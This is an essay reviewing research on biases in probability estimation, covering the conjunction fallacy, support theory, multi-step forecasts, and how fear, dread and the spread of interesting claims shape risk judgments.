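People who seem to break the rules of probability may have understood the question differently from the experimenter. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that in everyday speech "probable" can also mean plausible or credible, and that listeners normally assume what they hear is relevant. The description of Linda isn't needed to apply the conjunction rule, but it helps in judging which statement makes the more credible story. People may therefore judge credibility instead, in which case "feminist bank teller" is a sensible answer.

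To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom committed the supposed fallacy. The students then explained the problem to an imaginary person who didn't know the German word for "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases of the word were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students gave no mathematical paraphrase. The sample is small, and because the students paraphrased the word after ranking the statements, some may have described how they reached their answer rather than how they understood the question.

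Other words are ambiguous too. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) note in *The conjunction fallacy and the meanings of and* that "and" can express the order of two events as well as their joint occurrence. Someone who sees both statements about Linda may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

That last misreading can't explain the forecasts about Poland. The blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters who judged the break in relations on its own could not have taken it to mean a break without an invasion, because nobody had mentioned an invasion to them. They also answered on a percentage scale, which makes it less likely that they were rating how credible a story was.

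Bets can test people's judgment without using the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman asked students to bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it turned up on successive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which can't turn up unless the shorter sequence does too. Yet 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, presumably because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

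Later researchers designed bets to rule out misreadings. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) used unambiguous statements and found the fallacy as often with bets as with questions about probability. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson also found frequent errors with bets worded to discourage the misreadings. Tentori and Crupi (2011) review this research in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* and conclude that no method of controlling for misunderstandings has made the fallacy disappear.

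Wording does matter, though. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage in the heart attack problem, the share of students who made the error fell from 65% to 25%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute the drop to frequency questions being less ambiguous. Tversky and Kahneman think instead that people who picture 100 individuals can see that one group is part of the other.

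In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a category, and showed each participant only one category. The average answer was about 10 for bank tellers but 19 for bank tellers and feminists. Using the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" made no real difference. For James, described as a dropout from a bohemian family, the average was 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans and artists, so adding a detail that fits the person doesn't always produce the conjunction fallacy.

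Misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the errors about Linda, but it is a poor explanation of the forecasts and the bets.

### Support theory

If two descriptions of the same event can receive different estimates, people must be judging the descriptions rather than the event. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler (1994) built this idea into a formal model in *Support Theory*. Each description A has a degree of support, written s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to a person's mind. When the person compares A with an alternative B, the model gives:

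**judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))**

Suppose a traveller wonders whether a flight will be late. If the support for "late" is 2 and the support for "on time" is 8, the judged probability of a delay is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Someone then asks the traveller about a delay caused by bad weather, a technical fault, a missing crew member or anything else. The event is the same, but Tversky and Koehler assume that the parts of a category, considered separately, together have at least as much support as the whole category. If the four parts have supports of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their total is 3, and the judged probability rises to 3 ÷ 11, or 27%.

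Unpacking means replacing a general description of an event with a list of specific ways it could happen. This can raise an estimate by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten and drawing more attention to those they had already considered. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Others estimated 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) lists later studies that found similar effects on estimates of patients' survival, product failures and trial verdicts.

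Support theory also predicts that estimates for several rival outcomes will add up to more than 100%. Suppose three parties are equally likely to win an election, and each has a support of 1. A person who judges one party on its own compares it with "one of the others", a vague description with a support of perhaps 1.5 instead of 2. Each party then gets 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, and the three estimates add up to 120%.

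Unpacking may work partly because people tend to start by giving each listed possibility an equal probability. Someone who thinks of rain and no rain starts at 50% for rain, while someone who thinks of rain, snow, cloud and sunshine starts at 25%. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich, mostly confirmed that estimates depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

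#### What people miss when a list is incomplete

People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated each branch's share of failures, and on average they put 7.8% under "all other problems".

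Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the share of failures people assigned to that branch should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for what was missing. In another comparison, splitting one branch into two made people attribute more of the failures to it, as support theory would later predict.

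The same failure could lead people to underestimate strange events. If nobody has thought of a certain way for a disaster to happen, it falls only under "all other causes", and people give that category too low a probability.

#### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Most of these experiments asked about ordinary matters and took a few minutes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a more serious use of scenarios, the planning exercises in which governments and companies imagine several detailed futures to keep an open mind. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises on whether Quebec would secede from Canada and whether Japan's economy would recover or decline. Experts estimated the probability of each broad outcome and worked through stories of how it could happen.

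The stories raised the experts' estimates for many outcomes at once, including outcomes that could not occur together. The probabilities of those outcomes should sum to 1, but the experts' estimates summed to well over 1, so at least some were too high. The inflation was greatest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas and are comfortable with uncertainty. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, were less affected because they readily dismissed any story that didn't fit it.

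This is surprising because foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research. Their willingness to take many possibilities seriously seems to have made their forecasts worse when someone supplied a persuasive story for each one. This is a reason to write scenarios and estimate probabilities separately.

*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text for intelligence analysts, describes a similar experience at the CIA. Analysts who used methods for examining unlikely hypotheses usually came away taking those hypotheses a little more seriously. That might be an improvement if they had been too dismissive before.

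### When details lower an estimate

Unpacking a category into a list of examples sometimes lowers estimates instead of raising them. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that the effect depends on which examples are listed. People gave a lower probability that someone would die of "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than of "disease". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but someone who reads "disease" probably thinks of cancer and heart attacks, and the list turns attention to less common causes. The original version of support theory rules out this result because it assumes that a list never has less support than the category it replaces.

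Weak evidence for an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011), in *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, asked people to predict the results of public policies. People told about a measure that would slightly help a policy reach its goal thought success less likely than people given no evidence, even though other participants agreed that the evidence supported the prediction. Weak evidence for an outcome in the 2010 American congressional elections also made people less willing to bet on it.

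The researchers think that people focus on the weak cause they have just read about and forget the other causes that could produce the same result. They also tested whether people took the weak evidence as a sign that nothing better existed, and ruled that explanation out.

In thirteen experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor studied how giving a probability for each part can reverse the usual effect of unpacking. In one, 376 people read that everyone had a 58% total chance of catching a new infection from flea bites. They then rated how likely infection was on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", and the researchers converted each rating to a score from 0 to 100. People who read about one kind of flea averaged 56. Those who read the names of seven kinds averaged 61, as support theory predicts. Those who also read the probability of infection from each kind, such as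 8%, averaged only 48.

Karmarkar and Kupor call this the unlikelihood effect. It also appeared when the outcome was good, so it can't be explained only by people wanting to feel safe. Even a negligible extra risk could produce it. One group read that a medicine gave 70% of people a headache through its action on a protein. Another group read the same thing, and also that the medicine gave a further 0.001% of people a headache through a second protein. The second group was told of a slightly higher total risk but rated a headache as less likely, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5.

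The researchers' explanation is that each small number makes people think about how the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts more by averaging than by adding. The measure is a weakness, however, because a slider without numbers records an impression of likelihood. Many participants would presumably have written "58%" if asked for the probability of infection.

Averaging could also explain part of the conjunction fallacy. If a person mentally averages an unlikely break in relations with a more likely cause, the combination will seem more likely than the break alone. If the added detail seems less likely than the rest of the story, averaging lowers the estimate. Either kind of detail should lower the estimate, but on this account a familiar one could raise it and a strange one might lower it too much.

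### One path and many paths

People treat single stories and broad categories differently, so they can overestimate the chance that an event will happen in one particular way and underestimate the chance that it will happen at all. Two calculations show how large these errors could be.

Suppose a scenario has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is the product:

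**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.21**

The scenario has a 21% chance of happening, although each step is likely. A reader who averages the steps will estimate about 80%. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* warns analysts of the same mistake, using steps that are each 70% likely. Three such steps have a combined probability of 34%, and a fourth lowers it to 24%. Readers of a long narrative such as *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of the arrival of superintelligence, face the same difficulty.

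Now suppose that a disaster could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance. It is easiest to calculate the probability that none of them happens, which is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 60%. The chance of a disaster is what remains:

**1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40**

No single route looks alarming, but together they give a 40% chance. A person who can think of only three of them would arrive at 14%, even if all three estimates were correct. The unlikelihood effect could make matters worse, because someone who has just read the figure of 5% ten times may come away thinking that the disaster is improbable. (If the same conditions made all ten routes more likely, so that they tended to happen together, the total would be somewhere between 5% and 40%.)

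One person can make both errors, overestimating a vivid route and underestimating the disaster as a whole. For example, someone who has seen a film about one of the ten routes might give that route a 15% chance when the true figure is 5%. If no other route comes to mind, the person might also give the whole disaster a 15% chance when the true figure is 40%. If a critic then persuaded this person to lower both estimates because the film was far-fetched, the estimate for the route would improve, but the estimate for the disaster would get worse.

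Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who judge a plan by scenarios tend to expect success even when failure is equally probable. Success usually requires a series of likely steps, which make a good story. A careful plan can fail in many ways, and each may be too unlikely to be worth a story of its own.

### Does multiplying the steps push estimates too low?

Yudkowsky objects to dismissing elaborate predictions with calculations like the seven-step one, because one can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

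In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. He won it. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so his victory doesn't prove the calculation wrong, but a calculation like this can go wrong in several ways.

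Forecasters may forget that the stages are connected. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that his supporters are loyal, which makes the fifth easier. Suppose that conditions are equally likely to be good or bad for a seven-step scenario, and that each step has a 96% chance in good conditions and a 64% chance in bad ones. A forecaster who considers any step on its own will correctly give it 80%. The chance of all seven is about 75% in good conditions and 4% in bad ones, which averages to 40%. Multiplying the seven 80% estimates together would give only 21%.

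Forecasters may also be reluctant to call a step nearly certain. If each of seven steps has a true probability of 95%, the scenario has a 70% chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% makes a modest error each time but estimates only a 21% chance for the whole scenario.

Finally, the stages may describe only one route to the outcome. If a second, independent route also had a 21% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 38%. The 21% would still be right for the first route, but too low for the outcome as a whole.

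Support theory suggests a reason to expect low estimates from this method. A list of seven necessary steps unpacks failure into seven ways the outcome could fail to happen, so people who read it will tend to find failure more likely. An advocate who lists ten ways for the same outcome to happen will tend to make it seem more likely.

The fallacy can only affect people who multiply the probabilities of the separate steps, and many people don't. In *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome Based on a Sequence of Events*, Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) asked 215 physicians about outcomes that required two steps. For example, 67 obstetricians read about a baby lying in a difficult position during labour. They estimated the chance of a normal delivery, the chance that the baby would turn, and the chance of a normal delivery if it did turn. On average, their first estimate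 was 13 percentage points higher than the product of the other two. Among 84 lung specialists given a similar problem about detecting cancer, the difference was 20 points.

The connection between the steps doesn't justify these answers, because the second question already assumed that the first step had succeeded. The researchers asked another 64 obstetricians to estimate the two steps before the whole sequence, but their average overall estimate was still 18 points higher than their own figures for the steps implied. In all, 78% of the physicians gave the whole sequence a probability at least as high as that of one of its steps, and only one gave exactly the product of the two.

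Averaging can't explain all of this, because an average always lies between the numbers that go into it, and about 12% of the physicians rated the sequence as more likely than either of its steps. Arkes and colleagues suspect that many physicians didn't know they should multiply the probabilities, or didn't recognise that the rule applied here.

Their results show that people who judge a sequence as a whole tend to give it a higher probability than their own estimates for the steps allow. The products of those step estimates weren't necessarily accurate. The obstetricians' estimates for the first step alone ranged from 2% to 93%, so many of the products must have been far from the truth.

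Whether multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's steps gives too low an estimate depends on the forecaster's calibration. Suppose a sceptic rates each of seven steps at 80%, which gives about 21% for all seven. If steps rated at 80% come true about 80% of the time, even after the earlier steps have happened, 21% is a fair estimate. If they come true 95% of the time, the estimate should have been about 70%.

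## Do fear and other strong feelings raise probability estimates?

A detailed story about a disaster is often more frightening than a bare forecast, and the fear itself might raise probability estimates through the affect heuristic. For example, a man who doesn't know how many people die of leukaemia each year may notice that he dreads the disease and guess a high number.

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein and colleagues argued that feelings can change what people do without changing what they believe. A passenger may accept that a flight is safer than the drive to the airport and still be too frightened to board. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* contrasts this emotional response to danger with risk as analysis, in which people reason about the danger. Because people's actions may not reflect their beliefs, researchers have to ask for numerical estimates to test whether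 fear changes beliefs too.

### Feelings that spread to unrelated risks

For their 1983 paper *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic event and then estimate how common various risks and other misfortunes were. Reading the report raised people's estimates for many of these, and reading a happy report lowered estimates just as broadly.

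Johnson and Tversky found that reading about a fatal stabbing raised people's estimates for natural hazards at least as much as their estimates for homicide. They had expected the largest effect on risks similar to the one described. Availability can't easily explain the result, because a stabbing should bring other murders to mind more readily than floods. A better explanation is that the story put readers in a bad mood, which made everything else seem more dangerous. The higher estimates for floods were also clearly a bias, since one stabbing is no evidence about them.

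Later work suggests that the effect is sometimes narrower. In *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (2000), David DeSteno and colleagues found that sadness mainly raised estimates for sad events, while anger mainly raised them for events that make people angry.

### Judgments of risk and benefit

People who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has few benefits. In reality, high risk and high benefit are more likely to go together, because few people would put up with a technology that was dangerous and useless. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, suggest that people base both judgments on the same feeling, so someone who dislikes nuclear power will call it risky and also doubt its benefits.

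They tested this in two studies. In the first, they hurried people, which left less time for analysis, and the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit grew stronger. In the second, they told people about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology and checked whether people's judgment of the other changed.

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again.

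| What people read | Change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The first three results fit the affect heuristic. The last does not, because people should have felt worse about a less useful technology and judged it riskier. One possible reason is that the texts about low benefits were not upsetting. The one on natural gas, for example, explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigerators. People may also know that technologies with little benefit are rarely very dangerous.

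The replication is strong evidence that information about risk changes judgments of benefit, but it doesn't show that feelings are the cause. Efendić and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, so a text that improves one rating also improves the other. Risk ratings also aren't probability estimates. Someone may rate nuclear power as very risky because an accident would be terrible, even if they think an accident is unlikely.

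### Fear and anger after 11 September 2001

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in laboratory studies that fear and anger have opposite effects, so not every bad feeling makes the world seem more dangerous. According to *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and avoided risks, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took risks. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

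Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to beliefs that accompany each emotion. Frightened people feel uncertain and believe they can't control events, while angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. People who feel in control expect fewer bad outcomes.

After the attacks on New York and Washington, Lerner and other colleagues tested this outside the laboratory. Schneier (2008), in *Security Perception*, quotes the researchers explaining that the new test mattered because Americans in late 2001, unlike the people in their earlier studies, had strong feelings about the subject and knew a great deal about it. That knowledge might have made their estimates harder to shift.

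*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* describes the experiment, which used a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. The researchers asked some participants to write about what frightened them in the attacks and others about what angered them, then showed each group news reports chosen to strengthen that emotion. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and the number of precautions they planned, and anger lowered both. People who were frightened or angry before the experiment differed in the same way. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that angry people also favoured tougher policies.

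The estimates were very high. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people saw a 20% chance that a terrorist attack would directly affect them in the next year, and a 48% chance that one would directly affect the average American. The United States had about 285 million inhabitants, so an average of 20% would have been correct only if attacks had directly affected about 57 million of them. Some people may have counted a lost job or a cancelled flight as a direct effect, but both figures still can't be right, because the average risk in a representative sample is the same as the average American's risk.

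These averages combine the frightened and angry participants, so they don't show how much fear raised the estimates. Some of the error must have had other causes. The large gap between the two figures suggests that people thought they were safer than other people, even while greatly overestimating the danger to everybody.

Unlike Johnson and Tversky's stories, fear did not raise every estimate. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), a separate analysis of the same sample, compared five risks from terrorism with three routine ones, such as violent crime. People's estimates for terrorism depended on whether they were within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but their estimates for the routine risks did not. Part of that difference could be reasonable, since New York was a more likely target than most places.

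Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues returned to their participants a year later and found that fear again raised estimates and anger again lowered them (*Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, 2005). The emotions also affected judgments of how great the danger had been in the past year, even though people could look back on what had happened. This supports the original finding, although it comes from the same research group.

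### Did fear of flying cause deaths on the road?

After the September 11 attacks, many Americans stopped flying, and some of them drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in earlier years. He estimated that about 350 additional people had died on the road because they avoided flying, more than died aboard the four hijacked planes. He later extended the analysis to twelve months and estimated the total at about 1,500.

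Any such figure depends on how many people would have died on the road without the attacks, and on why road deaths rose. Jenny Su and colleagues disputed Gigerenzer's explanation in 2009, in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*. They found that traffic deaths had risen mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, and saw no matching increase in the distance people drove. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

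Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with a state-by-state comparison, *9/11, Act II*. Traffic deaths rose most where driving had increased most. Closeness to New York partly explained where driving increased, but highway miles and registered cars per inhabitant explained it better. The results support the view that people died because they drove instead of flying, though some may also have died because stressed drivers made mistakes.

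Even if the estimate of 1,500 deaths is right, it doesn't show how likely the drivers thought a hijacking was, because nobody asked them. Some may have thought another hijacking very likely. Others may have known that flying was still safer but been too afraid to fly, like Loewenstein's passenger. Still others may have wanted to avoid the new queues at airport security.

### Does a worse outcome seem more likely?

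A disaster that would kill a million people is more frightening than one that would kill ten. If fear raises probability estimates, people should give the larger disaster a higher probability than a milder event that is equally likely. Ordinary risks are a poor test of this because worse events tend to be rarer. For example, people correctly think a fatal plane crash is less likely than a delayed flight.

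In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009), Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn gave people a picture showing an event's objective probability, and varied only how bad the event would be. People gave higher estimates when the event would be extremely bad than when it would be fairly neutral.

Harris and colleagues explain the result by the unequal consequences of error, and don't think that severity distorts people's beliefs. Somebody could act to prevent the event in their experiment, and underestimating a serious, preventable danger is usually worse than overestimating it. A person who is unsure of the exact probability may therefore choose a number from the top of the plausible range.

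Suppose an engineer thinks that a dam's chance of failing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%. If errors in both directions were equally costly, the best single estimate would be 5%. But suppose that each percentage point of underestimation costs four times as much as a point of overestimation. The best estimate is then the number that has an 80% chance of being too high:

**chance that the estimate is too high = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%**

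For this engineer, that is 8%. Going higher would be wasteful in four cases out of five and helpful in one. The benefit in that one case is four times the loss in each of the others, so the gains and losses balance exactly.

On this account, the engineer hasn't made a mistake, but someone reading the report might make one by taking 8% as the engineer's best guess. An official who did this and then added a safety margin would be allowing for the same danger twice.

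In *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?* (2010), Joachim Vosgerau proposed instead that people become aroused when they have something at stake, and mistake the arousal for a sense that the event is likely. A gambler's heart beats faster at the thought of either losing or winning a large bet. Vosgerau found that people could overestimate the probability of both good and bad outcomes, compared with outcomes that did not matter to them.

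Wishful thinking would have another effect again, making people raise the probability of what they want and lower the probability of what they fear. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Estimate for a very bad outcome | Estimate for a very good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs of error | Higher, if underestimating it is the costlier mistake | Depends on the costs |
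| Misattributed arousal | Higher | Higher |
| Wishful thinking | Lower | Higher |

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a 2007 review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl, found little experimental support for wishful thinking, which psychologists had long taken for granted. Most of the favourable evidence came from a single game, in which people predict whether the next card drawn from a deck will be marked. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money than when it would lose them money. The effect was much weaker when experimenters asked for a probability instead of a prediction.

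In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (2010), Windschitl and colleagues tested a possible reason for this. If half the cards are marked, either prediction is equally good, so a player may guess the outcome they hope for while still knowing that the chance is 50%. Likewise, a person who says the world will avoid a nuclear war may be expressing a hope, and might still give war a substantial probability if asked for a number.

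The evidence that people exaggerate the probability of serious dangers is therefore stronger than the evidence that wishful thinking makes them underestimate it, at least in experiments that ask for probabilities. The experiments on severity show that it affects the probabilities people report, but Harris's and Vosgerau's explanations differ on whether it also changes what people believe.

### Estimates and decision weights

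Strong feelings may also act after people have settled on a probability, by changing how much it counts in a decision. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, published in 1992, they gave a formula for the weight w of a probability p:

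**w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)**

The number γ (gamma) controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If γ is 1, they are equal. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that γ was about 0.61 for gains. For a 1% chance, 0.01^0.61 is 0.060 and 0.99^0.61 is 0.994, which add up to 1.054. Raising 1.054 to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.090, so the weight is:

**w(0.01) = 0.060 ÷ 1.090 = 0.055**

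A person with this weighting gives a 1% chance of a prize a weight of about 5.5%, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets. The formula gives a 99% chance a weight of only 91%. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%. The woman who pays $300 for flood insurance against a 1% chance of losing $10,000 could be weighting her risk this way. At 4%, the insurance would be worth about $400 to her (if she values each dollar equally).

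The formula describes people who read the odds. Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learn the odds by trial and error tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. In the formula, the weight also does not depend on what the outcome is, so a 1% chance has the same weight whether the prize is cash or a holiday.

In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee challenged that last assumption in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people what they would pay to avoid either a loss of $20 or a painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

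| Outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss went up eighteenfold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. People had read the probabilities, so the shock did not lead them to overestimate how likely it was. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that people who imagine a shock feel nearly the same dread whether it is almost certain or very unlikely.

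Another reason may be that a shock is harder to price than a loss of money. People can easily work out that a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth 20 cents, and they can start from that figure when they name a price. A shock has no dollar value to multiply by 1%, so people may give a middling answer at both probabilities without feeling much dread at either.

Rottenstreich and Hsee also offered people a choice between $50 and a chance to meet and kiss their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 70% chose the money, but when each had only a 1% chance, 65% chose the kiss. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the choice with several thousand people for *Many Labs 2*, a 2018 project that retested 28 psychological findings. They did not find this reversal, and the tiny difference they found was in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the experiment with shocks, but the failure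 to replicate the kiss result is a reason to trust the shock result less.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term probability neglect for reacting to a possible outcome with little regard for its probability. According to *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, Sunstein uses the idea to explain why officials and the public react strongly to terrorist threats, which are much less likely to kill them than everyday hazards such as road accidents. The paper suggests that the same neglect could affect people deciding whether to use a self-driving car, if they dwell on a crash in which the car must choose whom to harm.

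Probability neglect and overestimation can produce the same behaviour but call for different remedies. A man who cancels a flight because he thinks the chance of a hijacking is 1 in 100 might change his mind if he learned the true figure. If he already knows the true figure but finds the thought of a hijacking unbearable, telling him the figure again is unlikely to help.

### Availability against affect

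Frightening events are often easy to remember, so a high estimate could come from either memory or dread. To compare the two, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, asked students in Basel how many people they knew who had died of various causes and how much dread each cause aroused. They then looked at which answer better predicted the students' judgments.

In the first study, 33 students were shown pairs of cancers, drawn from 24 types, and judged which of each pair killed more people in Switzerland. The students could not recall more deaths from the cancers they dreaded more, so the two explanations often made different predictions. When a student's memories and dread each favoured one cancer in a pair, whether or not it was the same one, memories correctly predicted 74% of the choices and dread only 54%, little better than chance.

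Dread mattered more when the researchers asked how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer. On this question, memories and dread did about equally well, at 60% and 62%.

The second study used 41 varied causes of death and 85 students, and the gap was smaller. Memories predicted about 82% of the choices about which cause killed more people, and dread predicted 77%. When other students judged which cause carried "a higher risk of dying from it", neither memories nor dread was clearly the better predictor. The word "risk" seems to make people rely more on their feelings, so researchers who ask how risky something is may find a larger effect of fear than those who ask how often it happens.

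Remembered deaths were also a more accurate guide than dread to which cause killed more people. In pairs of cancers, the one with more remembered deaths killed more people in just over 71% of cases, while the more dreaded one did so slightly less than half the time. Dread was much more accurate for the more varied causes, at 77%, because people tend to dread heart disease and cancer more than fireworks and measles.

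Deaths that the students had heard of from news, films and novels added almost nothing to the predictions once Pachur and colleagues took personal memories and dread into account. This is hard to reconcile with Lichtenstein and colleagues' newspaper study, though the students' estimates still show traces of the media's influence. Homicide was the 15th most common of the 41 causes, but it was the 4th most often recalled from the media, and the students' estimates placed it 8th. They also thought homicide killed as many people as asthma, which actually killed more than twice as many.

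Most students knew too few people who had died to make most of the comparisons from memory. Among the cancers, they remembered more deaths from one than the other in only a quarter of the pairs, but dreaded one more than the other in almost two thirds. In the second study, about 35% of the students fitted a pattern in which people first compare the deaths they remember and use their dread only if that doesn't give them an answer. Another 32% seemed to combine memory and dread.

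Pachur and colleagues measured memories and feelings but did not change them, so they could not show that either one caused the judgments. Efendić (2021) tried to change both in *How do People Judge Risk*. He asked 143 Americans about 11 causes of death, such as stomach cancer and homicide. For each cause, participants had to name either two or eight people they knew who had died of it, and some also saw an upsetting picture, such as one of a car crash.

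When Efendić asked for eight names, the median estimate of annual deaths was 30,000, compared with 25,000 when he asked for two. The pictures made no detectable difference. Availability could explain the effect of the number of names, but in 63% of cases people couldn't name anybody. People may also have taken the request for eight names as a hint that the cause was common, and so raised their estimates without recalling any more deaths.

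The study was also not a fair test of fear, because the pictures barely changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), people rated their feelings at 17.4 with a picture and 18.5 without one. Stomach cancer is already so unpleasant to think about that a photograph can hardly make it worse. Efendić also found some evidence that recalling more deaths made people feel worse, which in turn raised their estimates, but this indirect effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

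Pachur's results suggest that feelings matter most when people can't answer from memory, as with a disaster that has never happened. When Efendić looked only at cases in which people had named nobody, he detected no effect of either the pictures or the number of names he had asked for. But the pictures changed people's feelings by only about one point in a hundred, so he had little chance of finding an effect of dread.

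## Are the ideas that attract attention also the ones most often overestimated?

In the experiments on memory and fear, researchers chose which events people judged. Outside such experiments, people can only estimate the dangers they have heard of, and they hear more about some than others. If interesting claims spread even when doubtful, the most discussed dangers may also be the most overestimated. This could happen even if being interesting doesn't change how people judge a claim.

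### Why do people pass on claims they doubt?

People share some news because it would be interesting if true. In three experiments, 904 participants read true and fake news stories and rated how accurate each story was, how interesting it would be if true, and how likely they would be to share it. They were more willing to share stories they thought were accurate, and also stories they thought would be more interesting if true. They rated the fake stories as less accurate than the true ones, but more interesting if true. A person who shares a doubtful story may therefore know that it is doubtful. For example, a rumour that the local reservoir has been poisoned is worth mentioning to a neighbour even if it has only a 10% chance of being right.

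Participants were still more likely to share the true stories overall. Surprise alone may not help a claim spread. In two experiments in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, people shared information more when it agreed with their beliefs, even though it surprised them less. Making information more novel had no detectable effect on sharing. A prediction about superintelligence may therefore spread quickly among people who already expect powerful AI and slowly among everyone else.

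The blog post *Embrace interesting ideas* points out that people rarely repeat something they think is both boring and false. The dull claims they do repeat are therefore usually ones they believe, but they may repeat an interesting claim without believing it.

Suppose there are 500 interesting ideas and 500 dull ones, and 20% of each group are true. People repeat every interesting idea, but they repeat a dull one only if they believe it. They believe 60% of the true ideas and 20% of the false ones. A listener then hears 500 interesting ideas, of which 100 are true, and 140 dull ones, of which 60 are true. Among the ideas the listener hears, 20% of the interesting ones are true, compared with 43% of the dull ones, although both groups were equally likely to be true to begin with. A listener who gave every idea a 25% chance of being true, which is the average for all the ideas heard, would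 overestimate the interesting ones and underestimate the dull ones.

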